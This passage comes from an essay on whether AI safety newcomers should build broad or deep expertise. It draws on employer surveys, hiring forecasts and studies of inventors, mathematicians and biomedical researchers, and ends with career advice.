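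Read that way, they still weaken the case for T-shaped researchers, because a team can have breadth that most of its members lack. One co-author argued that five iterators, an amplifier and a connector would achieve more in interpretability than 30 iterators. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but if it is right, an iterator needs only enough breadth to work with the connector. The arrangement works less well for independent researchers, who have no teammates to supply the missing breadth.

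### How AI is changing the skills employers want

Employers already expect researchers to use AI tools. Google DeepMind's safety team allows coding agents in all its engineering interviews and expects most candidates who don't use them to fail. According to Kidd, some other companies have also changed their coding interviews to allow AI assistance.

Teichman's interviewees found that senior engineers used AI tools far more effectively than junior ones, because they could see when generated code was badly designed and correct it. Junior engineers often accepted such code, and somebody had to rewrite it later. This suggests that people still need technical depth to judge the work they hand over to AI.

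Employers still wanted iterators in late 2025, but they expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, while taste, strategic judgement, people skills and the ability to direct AI systems would matter more. Most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily running of experiments.

In January 2026, Kidd instead forecast that amplifiers would probably be most in demand within a year or two, because AI would reduce the technical skill needed to contribute and leave management as the scarcer ability. Newcomers preparing for the change therefore get conflicting advice about whether to practise devising agendas or managing people.

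Neither forecast has much of a track record. The people interviewed in 2024 disagreed about what the field would need in future. Teichman, when asked how well the 2024 report had held up, said that MATS hadn't specifically assessed it, but that the types still seemed sound and the emphasis was shifting.

Both forecasts favour breadth more than current hiring does, because someone who starts an agenda has to know what others have tried, and someone who manages several projects has to understand more than one. Kidd has also suggested that mentors might begin to value strategic knowledge again as AI replaces or supplements iterators. A newcomer who learns only to run experiments quickly is preparing for a job that employers want to fill now but think AI is most likely to take over.

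### The shortage of generalists

Employers also report a shortage of generalists, which in this field usually means people in non-research roles. In spring 2026, Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run AI safety programmes, described this shortage as one of the field's largest talent gaps. The roles they listed included programme managers, chiefs of staff and founders.

In a post announcing a residency for generalists, Kairos and Constellation report that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attract hundreds of applications but no more than five qualified people. These figures come from their own experience and anecdotes from other organisations. They also counted more than 20 research fellowships, with 2,000 to 2,500 fellows expected in 2026, and about seven fellowships for people in other roles, with around 300 fellows.

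Other sources support this. The leaders who answered the 80,000 Hours survey named chiefs of staff among the hardest people to find. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* (2026) adds chief operating officers, recruiting leads and programme managers. Zurek found that 52.4% of 349 leadership adverts were tagged for management skills and only 8.6% for research, though some leaders probably need more technical knowledge than the tags show.

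The shortage gives researchers no particular reason to broaden, because reading about governance doesn't make an interpretability researcher a good chief of staff. Breadth is more directly useful in programme management. Kairos and Constellation think that organisations can usually hire finance or legal staff from outside the field, but that programme managers need to know the field well enough to spot opportunities an outsider would miss. Knowing the field's organisations and agendas is a large part of a programme manager's job, whereas for most researchers it supports a different skill.

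### From getting hired to doing good research

Interviews and surveys record what employers say they want, which is useful to someone looking for a job, but they don't show which researchers later do good work. Employers see only the people they hire. They can judge a candidate's code within days, but they may need years to learn whether the same person would abandon a failing agenda in time, and by then that person may work somewhere else.

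In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of published material, Zurek warns that much of that material comes from MATS and Kidd. The interviews of 2024 and 2025 and Kidd's remarks are therefore not three independent confirmations. Zurek also found little information about how many fellows from technical programmes go on to build careers in the field.

Kidd said that 80% of 446 MATS alumni had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety, counting some independent researchers who live on grants. But job placements mostly reflect other organisations' hiring decisions. If employers give too little weight to breadth, broad fellows could do better research without getting more jobs.

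A better test would compare what fellows knew about the field when they applied with the quality of their research several years later. MATS could attempt this because it has hundreds of alumni and a public database of their papers. The result would need to be interpreted carefully, since MATS accepts only about 7% of completed applications. An applicant who got in with weak technical skills probably had some other strength, perhaps unusual knowledge of the field. Breadth and depth could therefore seem to trade off among alumni even if they didn't among all applicants.

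## What studies of scientists and inventors show

Research on scientists and inventors in other fields comes closest to such a test. Several studies use papers or patents to measure how widely people have worked, and compare that with how well their work did. Specialists generally do well, especially early in their careers and in fast-moving areas. But most of these studies measure breadth by what people publish, so a researcher who reads widely and publishes narrowly counts as a specialist.

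### Different kinds of success

The most direct test of the T-shape is a study of inventors at the manufacturer 3M, *Balancing breadth and depth of expertise for innovation* (Boh, Evaristo and Ouderkirk, 2014). Earlier research had mostly judged inventors by technical success alone. This study judged them by the number of inventions they produced, their influence in their technical domain, and the commercial value they brought the company by turning inventions into products that sold.

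Boh and colleagues found that inventors with broad expertise produced many inventions, though not necessarily influential ones. Those with deep expertise produced technically influential inventions, as measured by patents granted. Inventors needed both breadth and depth to have a strong record of turning inventions into successful products.

The result about products is the best evidence for the T shape in this literature. It makes sense, because someone who wants to turn an invention into a product has to understand what other parts of the company can make and sell. A safety researcher who wants a company to adopt a new monitoring method is in a similar position. Someone proving theorems about idealised agents needs that knowledge less, at least until somebody tries to apply the theorems.

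The study covers one company, and it can't easily separate cause from effect. 3M may have invited its most successful inventors onto more projects, which would have broadened their experience. Patents granted are also a rough measure of influence, since an invention can be patented even if no one ever builds on it.

Breadth may lead to more inventions because it helps people carry ideas and methods from one problem to another. In *Jack of all trades and master of knowledge*, Nagle and Teodoridis found that researchers who had worked in more areas were more likely to recognise new knowledge from outside their own domains and build on it.

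### Fast-moving and slow-moving fields

Breadth may also be more valuable in fields that change slowly. Specialists in these fields may run out of new combinations to try, and generalists can bring in ideas from elsewhere. When new results arrive quickly, generalists struggle to keep up with several areas at once, while specialists can absorb the results.

This is hard to test by comparing fields, because good researchers make their own fields move faster. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019), in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, avoided the problem by studying the effect of the Soviet Union's collapse, which they date to 1989, on mathematics. Soviet mathematicians were among the best in the world, but their government had stopped them from publishing abroad or working with foreigners. After the collapse, their results reached the rest of the world all at once. Integral equations gained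 the most, followed by Fourier analysis, while other subfields gained much less.

The study followed 6,358 mathematicians from outside the Soviet Union, all of whom had published at least four papers between 1980 and 1989. It measured breadth over those years with an index:

breadth = 1 − √(*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*₃₃²),

where each *s* is the share of a person's papers in one of 33 subfields. A mathematician with every paper in one subfield scores 0, and one who divides them equally between two scores 0.29. Specialists were those who scored exactly 0. Generalists were the top tenth, who scored above 0.29, and Teodoridis and colleagues dropped everyone in between.

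They then compared how each group's output changed after 1989, measuring output as the number of papers plus the number of citations those papers received. The figure below comparing specialists with generalists in fast-moving areas follows from their other estimates.

| Comparison | Change in output after 1989 |
|---|---|
| Specialists relative to generalists, slow-moving areas | 22% lower |
| Specialists relative to generalists, fast-moving areas | 43% higher |
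| Generalists in fast-moving areas relative to generalists in slow-moving ones | 37% lower |
| Specialists in fast-moving areas relative to specialists in slow-moving ones | 16% higher |

The study's main figure, an 83% gain for specialists, measures how much better they did relative to generalists in fast-moving areas than in slow-moving ones (1.43 divided by 0.78 is about 1.83), not the size of their lead. More of the difference came from generalists doing worse than from specialists doing better.

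Generalists may have lost ground partly because of competition, as people stopped wanting to work with them. Generalists in fast-moving areas had 31% fewer collaborators than those in slow-moving areas, while specialists in fast-moving areas had 18% more than specialists in slow-moving ones.

Generalists had also published more than specialists before the collapse, so Teodoridis and colleagues matched 2,038 specialists with 2,038 generalists who had similar records. The effects were slightly larger in this matched sample. The pattern also appeared in Japan, which had no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians. This makes it less likely that the results arose because Soviet emigrants took jobs and attention from local mathematicians.

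The result seems to favour newcomers to AI safety who specialise, because the field changes quickly. But the Soviet theorems added to what specialists already knew without making any of it wrong. Teodoridis and colleagues warn that specialists may lose their advantage when a discovery overturns the foundations of a field, as Einstein's work did in physics. The interpretability fads that Nanda described fall between the two cases, because a researcher who has mastered an abandoned technique keeps some general skill but loses the use of some specialist knowledge.

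In *Specialisation and the Career Outcomes of Inventors*, Bisset (2026) followed highly prolific inventors and found that the more specialised ones were less likely to contribute to a top-cited invention over the rest of their careers. This held after accounting for the kinds of inventors who specialise in particular technologies. Bisset calls the evidence suggestive and thinks specialists' knowledge may become obsolete late in their careers. If so, specialising could be right for a newcomer's first few years and still cause problems later.

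The mathematics study also provides little evidence about T-shaped people. A mathematician with eight papers in one subfield and one in each of two others would have a clear specialty and some range. The main comparison excludes this person because their score of 0.19 is too high for a specialist and too low for a generalist. Teodoridis and colleagues found the same pattern when they used the full range of scores, but a single trend from narrow to broad wouldn't show whether a little breadth is better than none.

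### The rewards for specialising early

The largest figures in favour of early depth come from biomedicine. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* (de Rassenfosse, Higham and Penner, 2022) analysed the papers of 29,197 researchers in three-year windows. It measured specialisation using the subject headings that indexers at the US National Library of Medicine give each paper. Researchers counted as more specialised if their main headings appeared much more often in their own papers than in biomedical papers generally.

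The study compared each researcher with themselves at other times, so that lasting differences between people, such as talent, would not bias the results. When a researcher's specialisation rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it varies across the sample), their papers received about 25% more citations each. The gain could be as large as 75% early in a career. It stayed well above 10% in mid-career and disappeared only 25 to 35 years after the first paper. The gain was larger for researchers who published less.

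These figures are often simplified. In the study, 25% is the gain in citations from a particular increase in one person's specialisation. The ETH Board's article about the study, *The days of the generalist are gone. Long live the specialist!*, instead reports that specialists' papers receive 25% more citations than generalists' papers, but the study didn't divide people into those two groups.

Everyone in the main sample had published at least 100 papers by 2009, so it excludes people who specialised early in a topic that led nowhere and then left research. It also excludes broad researchers who left for good jobs elsewhere. De Rassenfosse and colleagues got almost identical results when they repeated the analysis on 22,577 people with 75 to 99 papers, but those people had also done well. The 75% figure therefore describes the early years of people who went on to succeed, and newcomers can't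 know whether they will succeed.

Part of the gain may come from being noticed. A young researcher who keeps publishing on the same few topics becomes known to the people who work on them, and those people cite the papers. De Rassenfosse and colleagues do not claim that this is good for science. Being known could still help a newcomer to AI safety find work, because employers rely heavily on references from researchers they trust.

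A researcher can also count as a specialist on this measure while knowing a lot about several fields. De Rassenfosse and colleagues give the example of a researcher whose papers nearly all combine Alzheimer's disease, electrophysiology (the study of electrical activity in the body) and drug discovery. This person counts as very specialised because the same headings recur across the papers. An AI safety researcher who always worked on using interpretability to improve evaluations would look specialised for the same reason, despite needing to understand both.

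### The cost of changing direction

Many newcomers to AI safety already specialise in another field, such as physics or law. Specialising in AI safety takes them away from what they know best, and scientists who make this kind of move tend to do worse as a result.

*The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025) uses millions of papers and patents to measure how far each new piece of work departs from what the same person did before. It finds that impact falls as that distance grows. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an evaluator of an earlier version praised the data but thought the study paid too little attention to the benefits of pivoting. The evaluator also suggested that the timing of rewards might explain some of the penalty, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields.

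The penalty appears even among people who have barely begun their careers. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that PhD applicants who want to change discipline are less likely to be admitted. Those who enrol are less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work, even though they faced a higher bar for admission. Lost reputation and contacts therefore can't fully explain the penalty, which may come partly from missing training.

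A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to reduce the admissions penalty by about three quarters. This evidence is only suggestive, because applicants who can get such a letter may already know more about the discipline. But it gives newcomers a reason to work with someone in AI safety before applying for a long programme or a job.

*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) looks at American scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues and then had trouble getting funding as relations between the two countries worsened. Many changed topics, and those who did tended to be cited less, but those who stayed closer to their old topics lost more funding. Fewer citations alone therefore don't show that a scientist was wrong to change topics.

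Gradual changes of topic may also affect a researcher's impact differently from sudden ones. In the biomedical study, researchers whose topics changed more from one three-year window to the next received more citations in the later window. De Rassenfosse and colleagues don't treat this as a causal effect, because people may move towards topics they expect to do well. They suggest that an abrupt change hurts a researcher's impact in the short run, and that never changing topic reduces the benefits of specialising over several years.

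For a newcomer with an existing specialty, these findings favour an agenda that uses it. A statistician, for example, would pivot less by improving the design of AI evaluations than by drafting AI legislation. This gives some support to Ngo's emphasis on personal fit. But an agenda close to a researcher's specialty may still be a poor one, and none of these studies compares the disadvantage of pivoting with that of spending years on a problem that doesn't matter.

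### Exploring before focusing

The studies so far mostly concern how broad people are, but the order in which people explore and specialise may also matter. Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, studied what people work on just before and during a "hot streak", a run of unusually successful work. Their sample included 20,040 scientists with at least 15 papers and careers of at least 20 years. They measured success by the citations each paper received within ten years.

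To find a scientist's topics, Liu and colleagues grouped papers that cited the same earlier work. They then calculated how evenly the scientist had spread their papers over the topics:

*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + …) / log *n*,

where each *p* is the share of papers on one topic and *n* is the number of papers. *H* is 0 if every paper is on the same topic and 1 if every paper is on a different one. A scientist who writes two papers on each of five topics scores 0.70. One who writes nine papers on one topic and a single paper on another scores 0.14.

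Scientists' scores were unusually high before a hot streak and unusually low during it. John Fenn, for example, scored 0.55 while working on a range of problems in chemistry, then 0.25 while concentrating on electrospray ionisation, a way of preparing large molecules for analysis. That work won him a share of the 2002 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

A period of exploration that didn't lead to focus was less likely than chance to coincide with the start of a hot streak, and so was a period of focus with no exploration before it. When focus followed exploration, the probability was 19.2% above the baseline. This is a modest difference, which would raise a baseline chance of 10% to about 12%. But Liu and colleagues found the same sequence among artists and film directors, and it held across scientific disciplines and levels of success.

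The topic scientists eventually concentrated on was less likely to be the most recent, most cited or most popular of those they had explored. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that people weigh several possibilities before committing to one. They also found that scientists worked in smaller teams while exploring and larger ones during the hot streak.

Success could be causing the focus. A scientist who makes an important discovery will write more papers about it, and other people will cite them. That would explain the focus during a hot streak, though not the exploration before it. Liu and colleagues controlled for career stage and earlier impact, but they observed careers rather than assigning scientists a strategy.

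The scientists in this study explored by doing and publishing research on several topics, which takes far more time than the 50-hour surveys in the model of a newcomer's first 1,000 hours. Nanda's advice to try several short projects before committing to a longer one is closer to what they did, but a newcomer would have to choose some of those projects from outside interpretability.

### What carries over to AI safety newcomers

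Apart from the PhD applicants, most people in these studies had been publishing or inventing for years. An established scientist who explores a new topic already knows how to design an experiment, judge a result and write a paper. A newcomer has to learn these skills at the same time, so they may get less out of each topic they try.

The studies also provide little evidence about the kind of breadth MATS describes, which is mostly knowledge. If an interpretability researcher spent a month reading about governance but kept publishing only on interpretability, the measure in the mathematics study would record no breadth, and the one in the biomedical study would not capture the reading either. Some of the successful specialists in both studies may have been T-shaped researchers who read widely. The results are therefore a warning against spreading your own research over many topics early on,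 but not against learning what other researchers do.

Citations are a poor guide to whether research makes AI safer. A paper on a popular agenda can attract many citations because so many people work on it, even if the agenda never leads to anything useful. Someone who shows that the agenda can't work may save those people years and receive little credit, especially if they then stop writing about it. Judging which agendas are worth pursuing is one of the main uses of breadth in AI safety, and citation counts can miss its value completely. The commercial results at 3M are a more relevant measure because they depend on somebody using the invention, but sales are still very different from a reduction in risk.

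Based on this research, a newcomer could reasonably try two or three short projects on different agendas, starting with those that use skills they already have, and then concentrate on one for long enough to become known for it. They could keep reading about the other agendas in the meantime. The studies support the projects and the period of focus more than the reading, mainly because hardly any of them measured what people read.
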